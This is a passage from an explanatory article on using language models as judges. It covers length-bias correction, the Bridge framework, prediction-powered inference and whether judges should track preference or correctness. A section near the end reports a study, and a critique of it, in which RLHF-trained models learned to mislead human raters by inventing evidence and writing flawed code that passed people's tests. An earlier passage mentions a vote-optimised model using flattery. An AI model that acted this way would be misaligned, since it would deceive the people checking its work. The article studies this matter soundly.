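The θ terms are the overall strengths of the model and the baseline. L is the difference in length between their answers, in standard deviations, and φ is how much the judge rewards extra length. The tanh function flattens out, so a difference of three standard deviations has hardly more effect than a difference of two. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, d, which may affect the model and the baseline differently.

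The researchers first estimate d for every instruction from all the models together. They then fit the other terms for each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the old scores. For the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. They also limit φ slightly. Without this limit, a developer could shorten a model's answers to questions it handles badly, and the regression would attribute the losses to length.

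The correction can change which answer wins. Suppose the judge gives the longer of two answers a 65% chance of being better, which is a logit of 0.62. That answer is one standard deviation longer, so tanh(L) is 0.76, and the regression has estimated φ at 1. Length therefore adds 0.76 to the logit. Subtracting it leaves −0.14, or a chance of about 46%, so the shorter answer now wins. If people are indifferent to length here, the judge was overrating the longer answer, and the correction brings its verdict closer to human ratings.

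The method made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase had a p-value of 0.07.

As with style control, setting the length term to zero may remove real differences in quality along with bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the reasons an answer wins into *desirability*, which includes correctness and consistency and is independent of length, and *information mass*, which depends on length. In its experiments, length affected verdicts through the amount of information, so the correction can penalise an answer for being more informative.

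### Modelling the gap between a judge and people

To predict human preference, a correction should remove only the part of a judge's taste that people don't share. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimate that part with a framework called Bridge. It assumes that each answer has an underlying quality, Z_human, which determines how people tend to rate it. The judge responds to the same quality but also to measurable features of the answer, X₁, X₂ and so on:

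Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Here β is how strongly the judge responds to what people value. Each γ is how much more the judge rewards a feature, such as length, bold text or emotional tone, than people do. It is negative if the judge rewards the feature less than people do. For pairwise comparisons, Z is the difference in quality between the two answers, and each feature is also measured as a difference between them.

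People give whole-number ratings, so Bridge uses cut-offs, a_k, to convert quality into probabilities:

P(human rating is k or lower) = σ(a_k − Z_human)

A higher-quality answer is less likely to fall below any given cut-off. The judge has its own cut-offs, which allows for a judge that rates more generously than people across the whole scale.

Nobody can observe Z_human directly, so the researchers fit the model in three steps:

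1. They find the probability that the judge gives each possible rating. They either read it from the model's token probabilities or ask the judge 50 times and count the results.
2. They find the values of Z_judge and the judge's cut-offs that best reproduce these probabilities. With only two possible ratings, Z_judge is simply the logit.
3. They rearrange the first equation to Z_human = (Z_judge − γ₁X₁ − γ₂X₂ − …) / β. They then choose the β, γ and human cut-offs that make the actual human ratings most likely.

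Once fitted, the equations turn the judge's score for a new answer into predicted probabilities for each human rating.

In the earlier example, length added 0.76 to the judge's logit. Suppose people also like longer answers, and their preference is worth 0.5. The judge then overrates length by 0.26. With β equal to 1 and symmetrical cut-offs, Bridge subtracts 0.26 from 0.62, which leaves 0.36 and gives the longer answer a 59% chance of winning. Subtracting the full 0.76 would have favored the shorter answer, which most people reject.

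The researchers tested Bridge with six judges on human ratings from Chatbot Arena and from BigGen Bench, which has detailed rubrics. Fitted on 20 to 320 human ratings, Bridge consistently improved the judges' average accuracy and made their probabilities more realistic. These tests used no features, so Bridge was only rescaling the judges' scores. Adding features improved the predictions further, but by less. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, putting up to 80 of the same human ratings into the prompt as examples helped only slightly.

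#### Do judges really overrate length?

When Maia Polo and colleagues included features of the answers, all six judges appeared to reward length less than people did, on both sets of ratings. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also rewarded creative and engaging answers less than people did, and rewarded bold text more. If the finding on length is right, removing the judges' preference for length would move them further from human preference.

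These results seem to contradict those of Dubois and colleagues, who brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's by removing the effect of length. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that they studied individual answers, while AlpacaEval compares whole models. If a model is wordy in every answer, perhaps because its developers were aiming for a high AlpacaEval score, removing that advantage could improve the ranking even if judges undervalue length in ordinary comparisons. Their estimate for length also holds dozens of other features constant, so it does not measure the total effect of making an answer longer. The choice of judge does not explain the difference, because GPT-4 Turbo showed the same pattern in Bridge as the other six judges.

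Bridge may also make a judge's random errors look like a difference in preference, because it treats the judge's score as an exact function of quality and the chosen features. Suppose a judge gives length the same weight as people do but makes random errors. Since people tend to prefer longer answers, length still helps to predict the votes the judge got wrong, and the fit will suggest that the judge undervalues length. GPT-4.1-nano's coefficients for length, creativity and bold text were all three to four times as large as those of the stronger GPT-4.1. This may be because GPT-4.1-nano was less accurate, rather than because its preferences differed more from people's.

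It would settle the matter more directly to change only the length of an answer and have both people and judges rate each version. Soumik came close by having a model pad 50 short answers without adding new facts, but people did not rate the results. Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models preferred the padded versions, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short ones, so a single correction for length cannot suit all these judges.

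#### What Bridge can correct

Bridge can correct only for features that someone has measured. On BigGen Bench, three of the six judges rewarded writing quality less than people did, which suggests that Bridge could correct a judge that overlooks awkward language. But the researchers had a language model score fluency and similar features. If that model also misses translationese, Bridge can't correct for it. A dedicated fluency model, like the one Samuel and colleagues trained for Norwegian, might provide better scores.

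The form of the equation also affects how well Bridge corrects scores. In a simulation, the researchers gave a judge a bias with two parts, one proportional to a feature and one proportional to its square, and then fitted the usual straight-line model. When the two parts had equal weight, the average error in the predicted probabilities of human ratings rose from 0.2 to 7.7 percentage points. The estimates of γ stayed accurate, so Bridge could still identify the main biases even when it corrected individual scores less well.

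It can also show side effects of a prompt. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to answers with headers, the fitted model showed a clear penalty for lists but not for headers. A developer who tells a judge to ignore one feature of style should therefore check whether the judge has started to treat other features differently.

### Do the gains carry over?

Developers usually want a judge for models that did not exist when people gave the ratings. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) trained judges on answers from one generation of models and tested them on answers from others. Most of the judges had difficulty with answers from newer models but handled those from older models relatively easily. Continuing to train a judge as new answers arrived gave more balanced results than training it only on answers from stronger models or only on answers from weaker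 ones.

The multilingual judges had a similar problem when Whitehouse and colleagues used one of them, a trained Qwen3-4B, to improve a chat model. They trained the chat model to earn higher scores from this judge, then asked native speakers of ten languages to compare its answers from before and after the training. For the automated comparison, they used a different judge, the trained Llama 4 Scout, to avoid relying on the one that had guided the training.

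| Rater | Average score before | Average score after | New version won | New version lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 3.31 | 3.67 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Trained Llama 4 Scout | 3.36 | 4.22 | 69.7% | 9.6% |

People agreed that the chat model had improved, so the judge was useful for training. But Llama 4 Scout, whose average score for the old version was almost exactly right, overrated the new version by about half a point. The two judges were trained on the same human ratings and may have shared errors that the chat model learned to exploit. The researchers suspect that the judges respond to an exaggerated version of native style. Checking a judge against human ratings before this training would not have revealed the problem, because its average score was still accurate then.

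#### New questions and new judges

Bridge's improvements on BigGen Bench held for questions that were not used to fit it. But the researchers did not hold out any of the models that wrote the answers, so the test does not show whether a correction would work for a new model. *Samiksha*'s improvement from adding human-rated examples to the prompt has the same limitation.

Prompt changes that improve a judge on one type of question often don't help on another. The combined remedy in Soumik's study raised Llama's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 4.5 points but lowered its accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points. Step-by-step reasoning was safer because it made none of the five judges worse on either test, although several of its gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

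A prompt tuned for one judge may also be a poor choice for another. Kleinkop and colleagues tried 23 ways of revising prompts with both GPT-5.4-nano and an open model, Gemma 4. Only two were among the best trade-offs between error and cost for both judges. Developers who replace their judge with a newer model should therefore expect to repeat the calibration.

#### New languages

When Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the English ratings alone, it performed worse across the 47 varieties than the untrained model. Even after training on all 47, its accuracy ranged from 82% in Turkish to 38% in Bangladeshi Bengali. Chance could account for much of that range, because each variety had only about 38 test pairs, giving a margin of error of roughly 16 points.

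The small samples also make it hard to tell where training made the judge less accurate. Compared with the untrained judge, accuracy fell by 15 points in European Spanish and rose by 18 in Romanian. An average over 47 varieties cannot show whether the judge improved in a particular one, and 38 pairs are too few to tell. A developer who needs a judge for one language would have to collect many more ratings from its speakers, at least for testing.

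## How can a small set of human ratings correct a judge's scores?

A developer who cannot improve a judge can still correct the averages computed from its verdicts. People rate a small random sample of the items, and the developer measures the judge's average error on that sample and subtracts it from the judge's overall score. A few hundred ratings are enough to reveal a large error. But the corrected score is often hardly more precise than one based on the human ratings alone, and the developer needs separate ratings for each model and often for each language.

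### Prediction-powered inference

The average human verdict equals the judge's average verdict plus the average difference between the two. A judge's verdicts are cheap, so a developer can measure its average on thousands of items. The difference has to come from a few hundred items that people have also rated, or *labelled*:

corrected score = judge's average on the unlabelled items + average of (human − judge) on the labelled items

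Angelopoulos and colleagues named this method *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. If the labelled items are a random sample, the result is right on average however bad the judge is, because the judge's error appears in both terms and cancels.

Suppose a judge compares a model's answers with a rival's and picks the model's in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. The judge and people both rate another 400 comparisons, where the judge again picks the model's answer 62% of the time but people pick it only 51% of the time. The judge overstates the win rate by 11 points, so the corrected win rate is 62 − 11 = 51%.

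The precision of this estimate depends on how often the judge and people disagree. In the example they disagree on 108 of the 400 comparisons, or 27%. The judge alone picked the model in 76 of these, and people alone picked it in 32. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance for N unlabelled and n labelled items:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

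For a yes-or-no verdict, the variance is the share of wins times the share of losses, so Var(judge) is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236. The difference between the two verdicts is 1 or −1 in 27% of comparisons and 0 in the rest, and it averages −0.11, so its variance is 0.27 − 0.11², or 0.258. The total variance is 0.236/10,000 + 0.258/400, or 0.00067, which gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.51 × 0.49 / 400), or 2.5 points, so the developer would have done slightly better to ignore the judge.

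#### Giving the judge less weight

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and gives the judge an adjustable weight, w:

corrected score = human average + w × (judge's average on the unlabelled items − judge's average on the labelled items)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. If the judge had picked the model in only 59% of the labelled comparisons, that sample would probably have been a little unfavourable to the model, and the formula would raise the human average to compensate.

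*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best weight depends on how strongly the judge's verdict predicts the human one. In the example, people picked the model in 69% of the comparisons where the judge did and in 21% of those where it did not. A judge's verdict for the model thus raises the chance of a human vote for it by 48 percentage points, while using a weight of 1 amounts to assuming a rise of 100 points. The best weight is 0.46, slightly below 0.48 because the judge's average on the 10,000 comparisons is itself an estimate. Whenever the best weight is below one half, a weight of 1 gives a worse estimate than a weight of 0, which ignores the judge's scores.

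With the best weight, the human labels are worth this many labels without a judge:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts, which is about 0.47 in the example. That makes ρ² 0.22, so the 400 human labels, combined with the judge's verdicts, give as precise an estimate as 507 human labels would alone. Running the judge on millions more comparisons would raise the 507 only to 513.

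### Correcting from the judge's error rates

An older method comes from medicine, where researchers estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of human wins that it also counts as wins, and its *specificity*, the share of human losses that it also counts as losses. The judge's win rate combines correct wins and false ones:

judge's rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

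Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is *Youden's index*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. In the example, sensitivity is 0.843 and specificity 0.612, so the estimate is 0.232/0.455, or 51% again. But dividing by 0.455 more than doubles every sampling error in the numerator. The table compares the methods on the same example:

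| Method | Win rate | Standard error (points) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 62% | 0.5 | – |
| 400 human labels alone | 51% | 2.5 | 400 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 51% | 2.6 | 374 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 51% | 2.2 | 507 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 51% | 4.8 | 107 |

As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the Rogan-Gladen method has the advantage of still working when the labelled items contain a different share of wins from the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same. Suppose the developer reuses labels from an older set of comparisons in which people picked the model only 30% of the time. A judge with the same error rates would have picked it 52% of the time in that set. The full-weight prediction-powered estimate would then be 62 − 22 = 40%, while Rogan-Gladen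 would still give 51%.

This advantage comes with a large loss of precision. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough to make a Rogan-Gladen estimate more precise than the same number of human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to meet that standard, even in the most favourable case. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons seem easier to judge.

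#### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Chen and colleagues tried these methods on about 1,400 Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples, each using 10% of the human votes as labels, and counted how often a 90% confidence interval contained the true win rate.

The uncorrected intervals almost always did so for GPT-5.2 on the comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never for either judge on the comparisons with Qwen3-235B. PPI++ intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time, as they should, and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless.

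Correction clearly made the judges' scores less misleading in this test, but it does not seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed. The 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points by the standard formula.

### How many labels can a judge save?

For yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen labels, Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The most that a judge can do is therefore to multiply the value of each human label by

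1 / (1 − ρ²)

They also proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true scores at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, a judge can at most double the effective number of labels, however many verdicts it gives. A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one.

When a strong model makes few mistakes, many of the answers a judge rejects can be correct. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge assesses 90% of those answers accurately. If the judge's mistakes are evenly split between passing wrong answers and rejecting right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and each human label is worth 1.25 labels used without the judge. If the judge catches every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting right ones, each human label is worth 1.8. In both cases, half of the answers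 the judge rejects are correct.

The limit of two matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. It does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a strong judge grades a much weaker model. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. Selecting the items to label by a better method than random sampling can also help. One such method divides the items into groups and corrects each group separately, but Dorner and colleagues found that for leading models the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

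In their experiments, a judge usually less than doubled the value of a human label, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, yes-or-no judging more than doubled it only when leading models of the time marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of expert votes for some models but never fully doubled it. Having Llama 3.1 405B report how likely each answer was to be right, instead of a yes or no, helped somewhat. It slightly more than doubled a label's value for Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger models.

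A judge that often agrees with human raters does not necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random, the judge and the human raters agree on about 90% of answers, and the judge's average score equals the model's true accuracy. But the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0, so the verdicts add no information to the labels.

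In the worked example, the judge's weak correlation with the votes limits the saving. The limit of two does not apply, because the judge agrees with people 73% of the time and the model wins only 51% of the votes. Disagreement among voters also limits the saving on preference data. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people agreed with one another 81% of the time when ties were left out. If each side wins about half the votes, the judge's ρ² with a single person's vote can then be at most 2 × 0.81 − 1, or 0.62. Even a judge that predicted exactly how the public would split on every comparison could make each vote worth only about 2.6 votes.

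### The alternative annotator test

Researchers sometimes want to know whether a judge can take the place of another human rater. A correlation or kappa does not settle this, because nobody has agreed on how high it has to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result:

1. At least three people and the judge rate the same random sample, typically 50 to 100 items.
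2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher checks whether the judge or that person is closer to the ratings of the others.
3. The researcher counts how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. The judge wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the higher cost of human ratings. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
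5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The size of the allowance can decide the outcome. Suppose the judge is closer to the others on 15 of 100 items, the person is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 80% and the person's is 85%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins (p = 0.007) although the person did slightly better. With an allowance of 0.1, it does not win (p = 0.20). A judge can therefore pass because it is good enough for its price, even if it is not as good as a person.

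Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, though sometimes only with worked examples in the prompt. None passed on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench result is not strong evidence against the judges, because most comparisons there had only two human ratings, so setting one person aside left a single rating to compare with. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict in 68% of cases, while pairs of people agreed in 66%.

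SummEval is a collection of news summaries rated for coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency (whether a summary's facts match the article). Without worked examples in the prompt, no model passed on the four qualities combined. Most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency. With four worked examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini passed overall.

A judge that passes the test may still need correcting, because the test may not reveal a small bias, such as slightly overrating one model's style. When many people rate a model, their individual mistakes partly cancel. A single judge repeats the same mistake thousands of times, so the error remains in that model's average.

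### Why one correction does not fit every model

Subtracting the same number from every model's score cannot change the ranking, although measuring a judge's error only once would take far fewer human ratings than measuring it for each model. *Samiksha*'s judges overrated GPT-5 by about 0.35 points and Qwen3-235B-Instruct by about 0.09, so a shared correction would have left GPT-5 in first place.

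A judge's error can depend on the model it is judging even when the judge favors no particular style. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge that marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers. If the judge is right on 80% of the questions, it can rank a better model below a worse one. For example, model A might be right on all of those questions and half of the rest, or 90% in total, while model B is right on everything. The judge gives A 90%, because A shares half of its mistakes, but it gives B only 80%, because it marks B wrong on every question the judge itself gets wrong. Only a separate correction for each model can restore the correct order.

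Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Judge | Uncorrected | One shared correction (Rogan-Gladen) | Separate corrections (PPI++) |
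|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse. When two models share a correction, the Rogan-Gladen formula divides the uncorrected gap between them by Youden's index. Mistral Large's index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction turned a gap of −12.7 into one of about −33. On Gemma's answers the index was only 0.09, which means the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and no correction could recover much from its verdicts on them. Separate corrections gave the right winner but exaggerated its lead.

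Checking the index for each model in advance would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the two models were practically tied and their indices did not differ significantly. With Mistral Large as judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind in mathematics, and the interval excluded zero.

Some newer methods allow for such differences. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and one version lets those rates vary between groups of answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models. If the judge's verdicts are useless for a pair, that weight shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on human votes.

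#### Separate corrections for languages

A judge's error can also depend on the language. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six models score the same programming work in eight languages. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o gave an average score 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English and 11 points lower in Spanish.

One proposed correction needs no human labels. It shifts each judge's average score in a language to the level expected from how generously that judge scores overall and how the other judges score that language. Suppose judge A averages 70 in English and 50 in Spanish, while judge B averages 60 in both. Both judges average 60 overall, so neither is more generous, and their combined average is 65 in English and 55 in Spanish. The method therefore moves each judge's averages to those values. On a separate set of answers in seven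 languages, it raised five judges' agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%.

The two judges now agree that the Spanish work is 10 points worse, but they may both be wrong. Mahmood and colleagues point out that their method cannot detect an error that all the judges share. Such errors seem common, since Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that different judges tended to overrate the same languages. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each language did not fully remove the differences, partly because the spread of scores also varied and a change of language raised some items' scores more than others.

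Detecting a shared error requires human ratings in each language, which soon becomes expensive. An evaluation the size of *Samiksha*, with 14 models in 11 languages, has 154 combinations of model and language. Collecting 400 labels for each combination would require 61,600 labels, and each win rate would still have a margin of error of more than four points.

### Reporting a corrected score

An uncorrected score can look precise and be badly wrong. In the worked example, the judge's 10,000 verdicts give a 95% interval of 61% to 63%, which reflects only the number of comparisons. The interval for the best-weighted estimate is wider, at 47% to 55%, because it includes the uncertainty about the judge's error. That interval includes 50%, so it does not show which model people prefer.

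Fiedler recommends stating whether a score is corrected, which method was used, how many human labels it used, and whether those labels were for outputs from the model being scored. The report should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals. If these rates are poor or differ a lot between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

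Correction is harder in public arenas because they do not choose pairs of models at random and may show new or closely matched models more often. Sargent and colleagues weight each vote by one divided by the chance of choosing that pair, so a vote on a pair with a 2% chance counts five times as much as one on a pair with a 10% chance. In simulations, their method cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. They also proved that an arena with an imperfect judge has to keep sampling every pair at random some of the time, so the judge cannot completely replace human votes.

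Human votes alone can leave a ranking very uncertain. Sargent and colleagues report that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the data were consistent with the top model ranking anywhere from 1st to 29th.

### Choosing what the labels measure

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. In the worked example, the 51% is an estimate of how often people prefer the model. In the 76 comparisons where only the judge picked the model, the judge may have detected errors that people missed, but the correction counts all 76 verdicts as mistakes by the judge.

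The effect could be large, since Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers flagged errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers when about 25% contained them. Suppose a judge correctly found errors in 25% of such answers, and a developer corrected its score with 400 labels from crowd workers. The corrected error rate would be about 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 4%. That result would be statistically valid only as an estimate of the share of answers in which crowd workers notice errors.

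A developer who wants to measure correctness therefore needs labels from experts or from people with reliable reference answers, even if that means fewer labels. Cheaper, ordinary ratings can still be useful. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to crowd workers as well as to automated judges, so a few hundred expert labels could correct thousands of crowd ratings. The same limit would apply, so if the crowd were less accurate than the model being evaluated, its ratings could at best double the value of the experts' labels.

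## Should a judge reproduce human preferences or correct them?

Whether a judge should reproduce human preferences or correct them depends on how its verdicts will be used. Users know best whether an answer reads naturally and gives them what they wanted, but they often can't tell whether it is true. Developers who need to measure both preference and correctness should score them separately. They should be most careful when training a model on preferences, because the model may learn to make its errors harder to notice instead of making fewer of them.

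### The case for predicting preferences

LMArena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, holds that people's preferences are critical to identifying the best models. Visitors ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted. The company says about 70% of each month's prompts are new, which makes it hard for developers to prepare a model for them. On this view, a model "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community". LMArena has an interest in this argument because it sells evaluation services, but the argument could still be right.

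The argument is most convincing for language. If a native speaker finds a sentence unnatural, no expert can prove to her that it sounds fine. The Collective Intelligence Project extends the point to culture, saying people notice when something is off because they know their own language and history better than anyone. If a judge dismissed *Samiksha*'s raters because many of their complaints were not about facts, it would miss real defects.

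But people don't always have a single preference for a judge to predict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of behavioural research on this problem. One old finding is that people may choose A over B but score B higher. *Samiksha*'s raters did much the same with GPT-5, ranking it second in comparisons and last in standalone ratings, so no judge can reproduce both rankings with one score.

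People also give answers when they have no real opinion, and one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the labels depend on who supplies them, but it doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. The researchers accept that the problem is probably smaller when one answer is clearly better.

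For these reasons, some researchers who compare judges with people don't treat the human labels as the final standard. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) calls these labels a "noisy target". Kleinkop and colleagues say a judge should match the intended evaluation policy, and that human ratings are the usual stand-in for it. To apply this standard, someone still has to decide what the policy is.

### The case for tracking correctness

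Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, compares Chatbot Arena to choosing doctors by popular vote after two seconds of listening. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, nearly twice the round pan's 64 or so, so someone who trusted the answer could badly overfill the round pan.

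The 52% is hard to interpret, because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes or counted ties, and it runs a competing leaderboard. The graduate students who fact-checked answers for Chiang and colleagues agreed with the site's voters much more often. But the argument for correctness holds even if most votes are right. Voters who miss an error decide on other grounds, such as style, and a judge calibrated to their votes learns to decide on those grounds too.

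Developers can also aim for the votes directly. In April 2025, Arena said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Surge AI, that version reached second place, although it answered a question about the time with paragraphs of flattery, bold text and emoji. A judge that predicted the votes perfectly would have ranked it just as high.

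Surge also wants answers judged on more than correctness. On its leaderboard, Antidote, experts assess taste, such as the elegance of a proof or the right tone for an apology. Experts can't decide which of two apologies is better by checking them against a reference answer. Both companies value preferences, but they disagree about whose should count and how carefully those people should check an answer first.

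### What training on preferences can do

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation, because the model can learn to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model trained with RLHF also becomes better at fooling people. In one task, the model read a passage, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

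The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, which were small even then. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that people check code with a few simple tests.

The researchers then had people judge outputs from the model before and after training, using 250 questions in each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. None of the participants knew which version of the model they were judging.

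| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong human verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, people were wrong more often than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain this. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their errors misled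 people far less often.

#### Flaws in the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never received the passages. Reward therefore had so little connection to truth that the model could increase it mainly by sounding persuasive.

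They reran the training with the general reward, using the full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for much of the difference. Even without the text, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on other details of the setup.

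Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

The original study is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary preference training does, but it remains a useful warning about automated judges that have no source or reference answer. People did approve more wrong answers after the training, and a reward model without access to the passage is in much the same position as such a judge. A developer who trains a model on that judge's verdicts could repeat the mistake without cutting off any text. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and say that training on user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

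### Scoring correctness and fluency separately

A single score always contains a decision about how much each quality counts. Suppose answer X scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for fluency, while answer Y scores 0.7 and 0.9. If correctness has weight w and fluency has the rest, then:

score of X = 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w

score of Y = 0.7w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.2w

X ranks first only if correctness carries more than two thirds of the weight. With equal weights, Y wins by 0.8 to 0.7. A hospital might prefer X and a greeting-card company Y. Each can work out its own ranking from the four separate scores, but not from the two averages alone.

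Machine translation researchers scored accuracy and fluency separately in the 1990s, then moved mostly to single scores. Several now want the separate scores back. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) explain why the two can seem like one quality. Some sentences are easy to translate both accurately and fluently, so the two scores may rise together across a large collection. In ratings from an annual translation competition, the overall correlation between them was 0.39, but it was usually negative among translations of the same sentence.

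One example is the German translation of "I issued you a refund of the book". A version that used the ordinary word for "gave" scored 25 out of 25 for fluency and 23 for accuracy. A version that used the exact verb in a formal past tense scored 23 for fluency and 25 for accuracy.

Lim and colleagues proposed separate scores for accuracy and fluency as a cheaper alternative to detailed error marking, but did not test whether they improved evaluations. The study therefore does not support the headline that the trade publication Slator gave its coverage, *Separating Accuracy and Fluency Improves Machine Translation Evaluation*.

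#### Is the conflict unavoidable?

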